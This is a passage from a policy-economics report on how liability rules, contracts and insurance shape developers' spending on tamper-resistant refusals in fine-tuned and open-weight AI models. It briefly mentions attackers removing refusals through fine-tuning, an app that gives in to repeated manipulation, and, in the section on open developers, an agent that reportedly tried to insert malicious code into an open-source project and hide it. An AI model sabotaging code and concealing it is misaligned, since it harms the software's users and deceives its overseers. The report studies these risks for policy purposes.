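The firm wants the full $4 million of safeguards in every row, because any other amount would raise its total cost. When prices were left out of the calculation, a developer with a 36% share spent only $2 million. With prices included, a developer that spent $2 million would charge $25 million and leave the firm with $5.3 million in expected damages. The firm's total cost would be $30.3 million, so it would buy from a competitor.

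When the victim is an outsider, this depends on the law making at least one of the two companies pay, even if it doesn't matter which one. If neither were liable, the neighbour in the garden-shop case would have to pay the developer to protect her. She doesn't know she is at risk, and the thousands of other people who might be hurt couldn't easily organise to share the cost.

The result also fails if the law holds only the firm liable and the firm is judgment-proof, because the firm will then buy the $20 million model without safeguards.

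If the firm can't tell a protected model from an unprotected one, a developer could charge $24 million and spend nothing on safeguards. A developer with good safeguards could make its claims more believable by promising to cover the firm's damages. That promise would cost $5 million with good safeguards and $25 million without safeguards, so a developer without them couldn't afford to match it. In practice, developers' contracts mostly have the customer cover the developer's damages instead.

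### Bargaining over safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) drops the assumption that bargaining is perfect. In Tsoy's model, one developer sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would cost the agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation. In the main version, only the agencies bear these costs.

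Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Tsoy works backwards from the last step, because each party plans for what the others will do later.

In the competition, an agency with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, so agencies have a strong reason to avoid expensive accidents. An agency's cost per sale, apart from the access fee, is

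a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the developer used and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, and discounts the developer's data because it is less relevant to travel agencies. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces it.

Each agency adds data until another example would cost more than it saves. It therefore has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and makes up whatever the developer's data leaves short. Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half. If the developer uses 2,500 examples, they count as 50, so the agency adds 50 of its own. If the developer uses 10,000, they count as 100, so the agency adds none.

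Bargaining over fees explains why the developer may invest too little. Suppose $6 million of safety work would save each of ten agencies $1 million, and the developer's bargaining power lets it capture half of any gain. It would recover only $5 million through higher subscription fees, so it wouldn't do the work, even though the agencies would save $10 million in total. The agencies would all benefit from funding the work together, but each one negotiates separately, after the developer has decided what to spend. The developer recovers even less if it charges by usage, because the charge raises the cost of each sale and the agencies sell less.

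Let φ be the developer's share of the gain. With subscription fees, and while the agencies are still adding data, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests only a quarter of that amount. The chatbots are still equally safe, because the agencies make up the difference at greater expense. Safety suffers only if the developer's profit-maximising investment for the industry would have exceeded the agencies' target.

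Tsoy says only that the developer may underinvest, because other effects work in the opposite direction. The developer's work benefits every customer, so with enough agencies it may be profitable for the developer to do all the safety training itself. Competition also leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of each agency's gain comes at its rivals' expense.

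### Making the developer liable in Tsoy's model

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. The developer then cares how careful its customers are, so each agency negotiates its own safety training along with its fee. If the law merely moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, investment and profits stay the same because the developer passes the cost back through higher fees, as in the table above.

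New liability, on top of what the agencies already face, can either increase or decrease investment. The incentive to invest in safety depends on

(1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p)

where 1 is the most any customer would pay for the product and w is the cost of running the model. The new liability has a part that training can reduce, b_p, and a part that it can't, a_p. The first makes safety training more valuable. The second makes the whole business less profitable, so the companies sell less and have less reason to invest.

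Suppose the product is worth at most $1 to a customer, unavoidable costs are 50 cents, and avoidable accidents cost 1 cent before any training. New liability that adds 1 cent of unavoidable cost and half a cent of avoidable cost raises the value of the formula by 47%. If it instead adds 2 cents of unavoidable cost and a hundredth of a cent of avoidable cost, the value falls by 3%. Liability for deliberate tampering may currently resemble the second case, because the best defences for refusals barely change the worst outcome.

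Tsoy's model covers routine errors that become rarer with more training data, but not catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare counts the companies' profits and what consumers gain from buying the product, but not the harm accidents do to consumers. In another appendix, Tsoy adds this harm and finds that counting it doesn't always justify more spending on safety. This is because safer AI models reduce the companies' costs, so they sell more, and each additional sale carries some risk that training can't remove.

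### Why a weak safety rule might backfire

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers the final level of safety as long as the companies stay in the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds instead that a weak standard can lower safety when it applies only to the company adapting the model.

In the simplest example, the original developer raises the model's safety from zero and a specialist then raises it further. Each pays a cost equal to the square of its own improvement, and they share revenue equal to the final level of safety. If they split the revenue evenly, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

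Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it would have reached anyway. With the same equal split, the developer can stop investing and leave all the work to the specialist, which complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49. The same formulas imply that a weaker standard of 0.38 would reduce final safety further, to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level with no rule.

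In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, the two companies also bargain over how to split the revenue. The developer invests almost as much as before but takes nearly 88% of the revenue, which leaves the specialist with no profit, and safety again falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires in this simple game whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. Regulating both companies can avoid this. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25, because each can rely on the other to meet its standard.

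Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the other paper's simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The downstream company's response when the developer does less seems to matter most. Tsoy's agencies have a target and already fill any gap, so a standard below the target changes nothing. The specialist in the other model adds a fixed improvement to whatever it receives. Without a standard, a developer that cuts its investment gets a less safe product and less revenue. The standard forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the developer can save money at the specialist's expense. The timing of the bargain also matters, because Tsoy's developer negotiates after investing and so gets a lower fee for a less safe model, while the other model fixes the revenue split beforehand.

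The garden-shop software firm could fit either model. It would behave like Tsoy's agencies if it retrained its chatbot until the refusals passed a fixed test, and more like the specialist if it ran the same short round of safety training on any base model. In the second case, a negligence rule that required a little care from modifiers and none from developers might encourage developers to supply models with weaker refusals.

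### Customers who don't want the safeguard

In both models, the downstream companies want safety because accidents cost them money or safer products earn more. But someone who wants to remove an AI model's refusals won't pay extra for ones that are hard to remove, and might pay extra for a model without any. A developer therefore gets no market reward for resisting him, and may lose money if doing so makes him less interested in the model.

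A developer that gives its model away also has no fee to raise. In Tsoy's model, the mere existence of a free open-weight alternative lowers the fees a closed developer can charge but doesn't change how much it invests. If the agencies used the open model, safety would generally end up lower, because they would lose the benefit of the paid developer's safety work.

If the developer raised the price of its paid services to cover its liability for the free weights, a competitor that published no weights could undercut it. Joint liability for open-weight models would therefore leave much of the cost with the developer. The liability rule has the most influence over safeguards when, as with free weights, there is no price that can be adjusted to offset it.

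### Developers' contracts and licences

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises to indemnify, or cover, customers against claims that their authorised, paid use of its models infringes intellectual property, such as copyright. It makes no such promise for physical injuries. The intellectual property protection doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data or changes to the service.

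The customer makes a broader promise in return. It must defend Anthropic and cover it against outsiders' claims related to data the customer supplied or to use that broke Anthropic's rules. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, data a customer supplies for fine-tuning counts as the customer's content. If the garden-shop firm had fine-tuned a closed model under terms like these and the neighbour sued the developer, the developer could argue that the firm should pay because her claim was related to the firm's customer chats.

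The agreement also limits most other liability between the two sides to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The limit covers negligence and product liability but not the indemnities. Suppose the firm paid $50,000 in fees over that period and the neighbour's case produced the $100 million loss from the earlier example. If the developer paid her, it could try to recover the whole sum from the firm. If the firm paid her and sought the developer's 36% share, the developer could argue that it owed at most $50,000.

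The developer might lose both arguments. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the developer's own violation of the law, and American courts often require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence. The limit doesn't bind the neighbour, because she never agreed to it. If the firm has no money, neither clause makes much difference.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also protect customers against intellectual property claims, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features or modified the output. This gives businesses a reason to leave the safety features on, but only to keep their protection against claims such as copyright infringement. People who build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, are "solely responsible" as between themselves and OpenAI for output based on their content and settings.

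The publisher of an open-weight model usually relies on a licence to limit its liability. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the open-source Apache License 2.0, which provides the material "as is" and disclaims liability for damages. Meta's licence for Llama 3 also requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. These terms may help against an established company that built a product on the weights, but they can't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. Meta would also struggle to collect from someone who modified the model anonymously.

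An indemnity from a solvent customer can improve safety if the customer is the one that could have prevented the accident. The software firm would have reason to run its $1 million test if it expected to cover the developer's losses. If the law banned such indemnities, as the Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill would for frontier developers, the developer could charge more instead. But the firm would pay the higher price whether or not it tested the model, so the developer would also need to require the test in the contract.

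### How insurance could reward safeguards

Suppose the developer in the safeguard example bears the whole loss and buys full insurance. If the insurer can judge the safeguards accurately and adds nothing for its own costs, it will charge $25 million for an unprotected model and $5 million for one with $4 million of safeguards. The developer will still spend the $4 million, because that lowers its premium by $20 million.

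If the insurer can't judge the safeguards and charges every developer the same premium, better safeguards save a developer only the uninsured part of each loss. A policy that left the developer with 16% of each loss would lead it to spend $1 million on safeguards, just as a 16% share of the liability did. Full cover at a fixed premium would lead it to spend nothing.

Insurers have had trouble pricing AI risk because they have few past losses from which to estimate it and because one fault can cause many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed and lead to thousands of identical claims. A popular base model could cause the same problem if its refusals failed in hundreds of fine-tuned versions at once, particularly for an insurer that covered many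 of the businesses using them.

The lawsuits so far may not help insurers much in estimating how often a modified chatbot will put somebody in hospital. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. Patent, copyright and privacy cases were among the most common kinds.

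### What insurers have done instead

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest stops a business's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another excludes AI-related injuries and damage caused by a business's products or completed work.

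The definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The garden-shop chatbot easily fits this definition. If the garden chain's policy contained the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the neighbour's injuries.

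Some insurers have written their own exclusions. In 2025 Berkley introduced one for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, and to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Policyholder Pulse quotes language from Hamilton Insurance Group that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI.

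It isn't clear how many businesses have lost cover. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions were in force, and that no insurance product approved by state regulators was available to replace the cover. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

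These exclusions could greatly increase what a jointly liable developer pays, without any change in the law. In the $100 million example, the modifier could pay $36 million and the developer owed the remaining $64 million. Suppose $32 million of the modifier's money would have come from its insurer. If the insurer excludes AI, the modifier can pay only $4 million and the developer owes $96 million. Under proportionate liability, the developer owes $36 million with or without the exclusion, but the exclusion reduces the victim's recovery from $72 million to $40 million.

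Exclusions don't reward better safeguards, because a business with an excellent model loses its cover along with everyone else. An insurer that covers the risk at least has a reason to ask about safety. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover for AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions. A lawyer who represents policyholders told Insurance Journal that competition might lead some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium.

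A few companies specialise in AI insurance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover businesses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Both companies examine an AI system before insuring it, so they could reward safer systems. But they mainly serve businesses that build or use AI products, and it isn't clear that any insurer charges a model's original developer less because the model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning.

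Insurers may also need new ways to judge safeguards. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The article features Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to give insurers the evidence they need to set prices. Test results like those from TamperBench could be part of that evidence. An insurer that covered hundreds of businesses using the same base model would have more reason than any one of them to pay for such tests, and could charge less to cover businesses whose models did well.

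For a closed model, the insurer could also make cover depend on continued monitoring and raise the premium if the safeguards began to fail. With open weights, it could refuse to renew the policy, but the developer would still be liable for copies that people had already downloaded.

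## Other ways a developer can reduce its liability

A developer that can't pass its liability on to customers or an insurer can still reduce it without building a better safeguard. It can change what it releases and who gets it, or arrange its business so that victims collect less. Some of these options are cheaper than research into tamper resistance, and some don't prevent any accidents.

Which ones a developer can use depends mostly on whether it publishes its weights:

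| Response | Open-weight developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Build tamper-resistant safeguards | Only before release | At any time |
| Keep the weights private | For future models only | Already does |
| Release a weaker model | Yes | Yes |
| Limit or screen fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Vet customers | Only if it shares the weights privately | Yes |
| Leave a jurisdiction | Partly, since copies still travel | Yes |
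| Move risky work to an affiliate with little money | Yes | Yes |
| Spend more on legal defence | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping more control over the model

A developer that has been publishing its weights can keep control of its next model by keeping the weights on its own servers. But it then gives up whatever it hoped to gain by publishing, such as customers for a paid service or improvements by outsiders.

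Closing a model should reduce the number of accidents, but the developer stays liable for those that still happen. The developer's records will also make it easier for victims to prove their case. The developer's expected liability could therefore fall by less than the expected harm.

A developer can instead publish a weaker model, either a smaller one or one trained without the riskiest material, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This helps only if modifiers can't easily restore the missing ability.

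The developer of a closed model can also restrict fine-tuning. It could offer fine-tuning only for its less capable models, or have customers instead write standing instructions that the model reads before every chat. The software firm in the garden-shop case mainly wanted a friendlier tone, and written instructions might have achieved that without changing the weights and thereby affecting the model's refusals. Screening fine-tuning jobs is less restrictive but less reliable, since the auditing agent described earlier missed more than four in ten hostile models.

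Vetting customers deters people who want to stay anonymous but does little about careless customers, because a careless software firm that works for garden shops would pass any reasonable check. The developer could also ask customers to prove they have insurance. Joint liability makes the developer cover whatever a modifier can't pay, so a closed developer has a strong reason to turn away customers who couldn't pay, including many start-ups that would have done no harm.

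a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* predicts that developers would go further if courts regularly held them liable for their users' misuse, and would severely limit both the features they offer and the people allowed to use them. (a16z is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the question.) The firm gives the example of an app that refuses illegal requests but gives in after repeated manipulation. To bring the risk close to zero, the provider might refuse whole subjects or make every answer generic. A shop assistant that wouldn't discuss pests would never have poisoned the neighbour, but it would have been fairly useless to a garden centre.

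### Reducing the bill without reducing the harm

A developer that keeps its weights closed can refuse customers from a state with strict liability rules. One that publishes its weights can forbid their use there in its licence, but people will still bring copies in. In either case, a victim may be able to sue in her own state's courts. To be protected, the developer has to keep its assets where those courts can't reach them, which for a large company means moving much more than the site that hosts the weights.

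Rules could differ considerably between American states. In November 2026 three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI. The sponsors describe these requirements as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The venture capital firm a16z wants Congress to set the liability rules for developing AI and the states to deal with harmful uses within their borders, so that start-ups don't face conflicting rules.

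Moving the risky work to an affiliate can be much cheaper than moving the company. In the earlier safeguard example, modified versions of an unprotected model have a 25% chance of causing a $100 million accident. If the developer publishes the weights through a subsidiary with only $4 million in assets, the group expects to lose $1 million. Even if safeguards work well, the first dollar spent on them saves the group no more than a dollar, so the group spends nothing on them.

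Using an affiliate works only if the law treats the two companies as separate, which the ARCH Act sometimes wouldn't. An affiliate is also better suited to a single release of free model weights than to a popular paid service, because the service's revenue would build up in the affiliate, where victims could collect it.

A developer can also spend more on lawyers. Suppose a $14 million defence halves its chance of losing a $100 million case. An accident then costs the developer $64 million on average, so it spends $3 million on safeguards instead of $4 million. Joint liability makes both lawyers and safeguards more valuable. Halving the chance of losing saves $50 million if the developer owes the whole loss, but only $18 million if it owes 36%.

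Big companies can defend themselves in court more easily than start-ups. a16z points out that many start-ups don't employ even one in-house lawyer, and it wants courts to be able to dismiss weak claims early. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make a defence harder in catastrophe cases by allowing class actions and banning forced arbitration and liability waivers.

Preparing for lawsuits can also discourage safety research. A developer that measures how easily people can remove its model's refusals creates evidence that it foresaw the removal, so its lawyers might prefer that it not run the test. a16z proposes that developers shouldn't face more liability for anticipating misuse and building protections against it. Such a rule would help research on tamper resistance, provided it didn't also protect a developer that found a weakness and ignored it.

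Finally, a developer can try to change the law. If it succeeds, it could save more money than it would with any safeguard. In 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. PPC Land describes this as a shift for OpenAI, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills rather than supporting permissive ones.

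### When a liable developer withholds its model

So far in the safeguard example, the developer releases its model whatever the liability rule. Now suppose it can choose whether to publish the weights, and that publishing them is worth $12 million more to it than keeping them private. Liability is strict, and s is again its spending on safeguards in millions of dollars.

If safeguards work as well as in the earlier calculations, the expected harm in millions is 25/(1 + s). If they barely work, it is

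25/(1 + 0.02s)

In the second case, the first $1 million of spending prevents only about $0.5 million of harm, and later spending prevents even less, so no developer would buy such safeguards to save on damages.

| Share of the loss the developer bears | Safeguards work well | Safeguards barely work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Spends $4m, expects $5m in damages, releases | Would expect $25m in damages, withholds |
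| 36% | Spends $2m, expects $3m in damages, releases | Spends nothing, expects $9m in damages, releases |

When safeguards work well, full liability leads the developer to improve them, and it still gains $3 million by releasing the weights. When they barely work, full liability doesn't change the safeguards, but it stops the developer from releasing the weights, because release is worthwhile only if the developer bears less than 48% of the loss. If a jury assigned it 36%, it would therefore release them under proportionate liability. It wouldn't under joint liability if the modifier had no money, because it would then bear the whole loss.

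Safeguards can fall between these extremes. If each dollar spent on a safeguard were half as effective as in the good case, a fully liable developer that had to release the model would spend about $5.1 million and expect about $7.1 million in damages. The total is slightly over $12 million, so the developer would withhold the model and never build the safeguard. A safeguard may therefore be well worth building if the model is released, but not effective enough to make release profitable.

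A developer could compromise by publishing a weaker model. Suppose this model is worth $8 million to the developer and would cause $5 million of expected harm with no safeguards. If the developer is fully liable and its safeguards barely work, it gains $3 million by publishing the weaker model, so it would choose that over publishing nothing.

Whether withholding is good for society depends on benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose releasing the full model is worth $30 million to society, including $12 million to the developer. If safeguards barely work, release does $25 million of harm, so society misses out on a net benefit of $5 million when the developer withholds the model. If release were worth only $20 million to society, withholding would avoid a net loss of $5 million, and the developer with a 36% share would be wrong to publish.

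Full liability can stop a worthwhile release because the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Reducing its liability can correct this, but victims then bear more of the cost. A government could instead keep full liability and pay the developer to publish. In the example, any payment over $13 million would be enough, and victims would still be compensated.

The result is different under negligence. If a court considers only safeguards and finds none worth requiring, the developer owes nothing and publishes, even if the release does more harm than good. If the court would find publishing itself careless, the developer does not publish.

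### Whether liability would end open release

Opponents of upstream liability have long argued that it would lead developers to stop publishing weights. In 2024, Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that California's proposed bill SB 1047 would make developers liable for other people's harmful modifications. It also complained that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which guardrails would protect a developer from liability, and predicted that developers would keep their models closed. The governor vetoed the bill.

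In July 2026 the argument turned to competition with China. Moonshot had just presented Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that a week later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and other companies published a letter defending open weights. By 3 August more than 270 organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, had signed it.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed letter on Microsoft's site, argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also gives safety reasons for open weights: many outsiders can look for weaknesses in an open model, people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and a few closed models would be "single points of failure". The letter concedes that developers lose control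 of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The letter warns against "premature restrictions on open models" that could drive innovation overseas, but it doesn't mention liability. The immediate threat was a ban or limit on open-weight models, which the Trump administration had considered, according to Masnick (2026). A liability rule wouldn't ban these models, but it could have much the same effect on a developer whose safeguards barely work.

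a16z makes the link to liability directly. It argues that a developer who is liable for misuse by strangers will try to limit what strangers can do, and so will be less likely to publish. It proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce, with exceptions where the developer is clearly at fault, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing. It also wants proportionate liability instead of joint liability, possible caps on damages, and a deadline for claims that runs from a product's commercial release.

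The presumption is more appropriate for a poisoner who asked for a recipe than for a customer who asked about wasps. Proportionate liability would protect a small developer from a ruinous judgment for a minor fault, but it would leave the victim undercompensated if the modifier had no money. A deadline for bringing claims is easier to justify for open weights than for most products, because the publisher can't repair old copies.

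Both sides have commercial interests. All the model developers among the letter's first 25 signatories already published weights, according to Tom's Hardware, and other signatories sold chips, servers or cloud computing to people who run models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed within days, but Anthropic didn't. Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes open models useful. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) notes that large American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

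### The case for keeping open developers liable

Supporters of liability can answer part of the objection. The ARCH Act covers only frontier developers and catastrophes, and it exempts universities, so a laboratory that published a small model would face no new liability under it. But the Act does cover the companies most able to publish an advanced open model.

Another reply is that the leading American labs already keep their best models closed for reasons other than liability. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that they don't even publish their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to imitate a better one. Protecting these labs from liability wouldn't remove that fear. Liability probably matters more to companies that would profit only slightly from publishing.

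The labs want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the exemption on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This resembles paying developers to publish, except that they receive a legal privilege instead of money. The evaluation could test how well a model's refusals survive fine-tuning. But if the standard were too strict, no model would pass and none would be published.

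Both open and closed models pose risks. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any government programme for assessing AI risks should include open-weight models, though it accepts that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed ones. In one, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, takes a position between exemption and full liability. He thinks the law should regulate open developers, but their duties should match what they know and control. His main example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages when they set up an account. Apple and Microsoft could do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not have user accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators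 revised the bill to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

The same exclusion would go too far for AI models, since it would free a publisher from responsibility simply because its licence allowed changes, and Slater's principle doesn't require it. Before release, the developer controls the training data and can test whether the model's refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. A duty to manage the data and run that test therefore fits what the developer knows and controls, but a duty to monitor every later copy doesn't. One weakness of the principle is that a developer could reduce its duties by giving up control, so a court would need to judge the decision to publish by what the developer knew when it still had a choice.

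### Where modifiers go instead

Withholding a model, or protecting it better, prevents harm only if modifiers don't find a substitute. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, so someone denied a closed model's help with an attack may soon be able to get it from an open-weight model.

Many of the strongest substitutes are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights, with developers increasingly starting from Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open model released in June 2026, scored 47.7 on a general index of ability, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. If liability led Nvidia to stop publishing open models, anyone willing to use a Chinese model could download a higher-scoring one.

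Suppose the developer in the example withholds its model because safeguards barely work. If no substitute exists, withholding the model prevents $25 million of harm and costs society $30 million in benefits. Now suppose a foreign model is available, and nine-tenths of the harm and two-thirds of the benefits move to it. More of the harm moves because attackers don't care who made their model, while some honest users may refuse one whose maker is subject to Beijing's content rules. Withholding then prevents only $2.5 million of harm and costs $10 million in benefits, so the net loss grows from $5 million to $7.5 million. The victims of the remaining $22.5 million of harm will struggle to sue the foreign model's maker.

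Switching could even increase the harm. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to prompt into breaking their safety rules. A careless firm that switched to such a model would start with weaker refusals.

Withholding does more good if the harm comes mainly from careless businesses that would switch to a monitored, closed service, as the garden-shop firm could easily have done. If only a tenth of the harm persisted after the switch, and society still lost $10 million in benefits, withholding would prevent $22.5 million of harm, for a net gain of $12.5 million. Substitution is therefore a stronger objection to liability for deliberate attacks than to liability for accidents.

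Attackers can also use older models that people have already downloaded instead of a new, protected one. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but an agency can't switch off downloaded copies. Kimi K3 did far worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking tasks, so an attacker who doesn't retrain K3 would find it a poor replacement. Protecting a new model achieves much less when it is only slightly better than the last one.

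Victims may still be able to sue a company in their own country. Because the weights are public, American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI can host Chinese models and sell access to them. A host controls its own servers and could monitor the models' answers. Businesses that build products on these models are also within a court's reach.

Joint liability gives those businesses, though not an anonymous attacker, a reason to prefer a developer that victims can sue. Suppose a jury assigns 36% of a $100 million loss to the developer, 44% to the software firm and 20% to the garden chain, and that the firm and the chain can both pay. If victims can't sue the developer, the firm and the chain together owe $64 million under proportionate liability but the full $100 million under joint liability. Under joint liability, then, choosing a developer that can't be sued costs them an extra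 $36 million after an accident. A law like the ARCH Act, which exempts independent modifiers and deployers, would remove that reason.

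## What happened when other industries faced similar liability

Nobody has measured how a liability rule changes the tamper resistance of AI models. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, chemical plants, medical implants, pistols and painkillers. Some of it contradicts the economic models, which predict that joint liability makes a solvent company more careful when the other wrongdoers can't pay.

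### Fewer deaths after states cut back joint liability

Most American states have cut back joint liability since the early 1980s. By 2012, 37 states had significantly modified or abolished it, according to *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016). Because states made these changes in different years, researchers can compare how accidents changed in states that had reformed the rule and in states that hadn't.

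*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that deaths from accidental injuries fell when states cut back joint liability. Deaths should have risen if joint liability makes people careful. Caps on punitive damages, which also reduce what a wrongdoer can expect to pay, made no statistically significant difference to deaths.

Their explanation, as Marchand summarises it, is that the rule affects who gets sued. Under joint liability, a victim sues the richest defendant, such as a hospital. The hospital gains little by bringing a doctor who can't pay much into the case, because it will have to cover the doctor's unpaid share anyway. Under proportionate liability, the hospital avoids the doctor's whole share by blaming the doctor, even if the doctor can't pay. Doctors who expect to be in court then have more reason to be careful.

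The same could happen to the software firm in the garden-shop case. Suppose the firm has $2 million, the loss is $100 million, and a jury would assign 36% of the responsibility to the upstream developer and 64% to the firm. Under joint liability, the developer can recover at most $2 million from the firm, less legal fees, so it might not pursue the firm at all. Under proportionate liability, blaming the firm saves the developer $64 million, so the developer will certainly do it, and the firm will lose everything it has.

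That gives the firm only a small reason to take care. If the developer spends $2 million on safeguards, as in the earlier example, the chance of an accident is about 8.3%, and the firm expects to lose about $167,000. A test that removed 36% of the risk would save it $60,000. The firm might spend a few days asking its modified model dangerous questions, but it wouldn't pay for the $1 million test from that example.

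An anonymous modifier has nothing to lose under either rule. Assigning him part of the blame reduces what the developer owes by as much as blaming a firm that victims can find, but it makes nobody more careful. Carvell and colleagues' explanation therefore supports proportionate liability when modifiers are small firms that victims can find, but not when they are strangers who remove a model's refusals and can't be traced.

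The result is also hard to apply to safeguards because the study counted deaths, which depend on everyone's care. Hospitals could have become less careful while doctors' extra care more than made up for it. Similarly, proportionate liability could reduce accidents with modified models while leading developers to spend less on tamper resistance. A fall in accidents therefore wouldn't show that joint liability fails to improve the developer's own safeguards.

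Other medical studies had similar findings. Currie and MacLeod (2008) examined American births from 1989 to 2001 and found fewer caesarean sections, and fewer complications of labour and delivery, after states cut back joint liability. Caps on punitive damages increased caesareans. Iizuka used hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007 and found that cutting back joint liability reduced preventable complications, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*.

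Marchand looked for the same pattern in industrial pollution and found that companies released less hazardous waste after states cut back joint liability. This evidence is weaker than the hospital studies because it comes from a graduate policy essay that treats nearly every state with a mixed system as having proportionate liability, although some of those states cut back joint liability only for certain kinds of cases. But the hospital studies involve doctors, who are named in patients' records and have a licence and a reputation to lose. Most people who modify AI models can't be identified this way and have no licence or reputation at stake.

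### Pollution after parent companies gained protection

Chemical plants give more direct evidence about how liability affects engineering. Superfund, a 1980 US law, makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the company that ran the site, so it matters a great deal whether the government can collect from its parent company.

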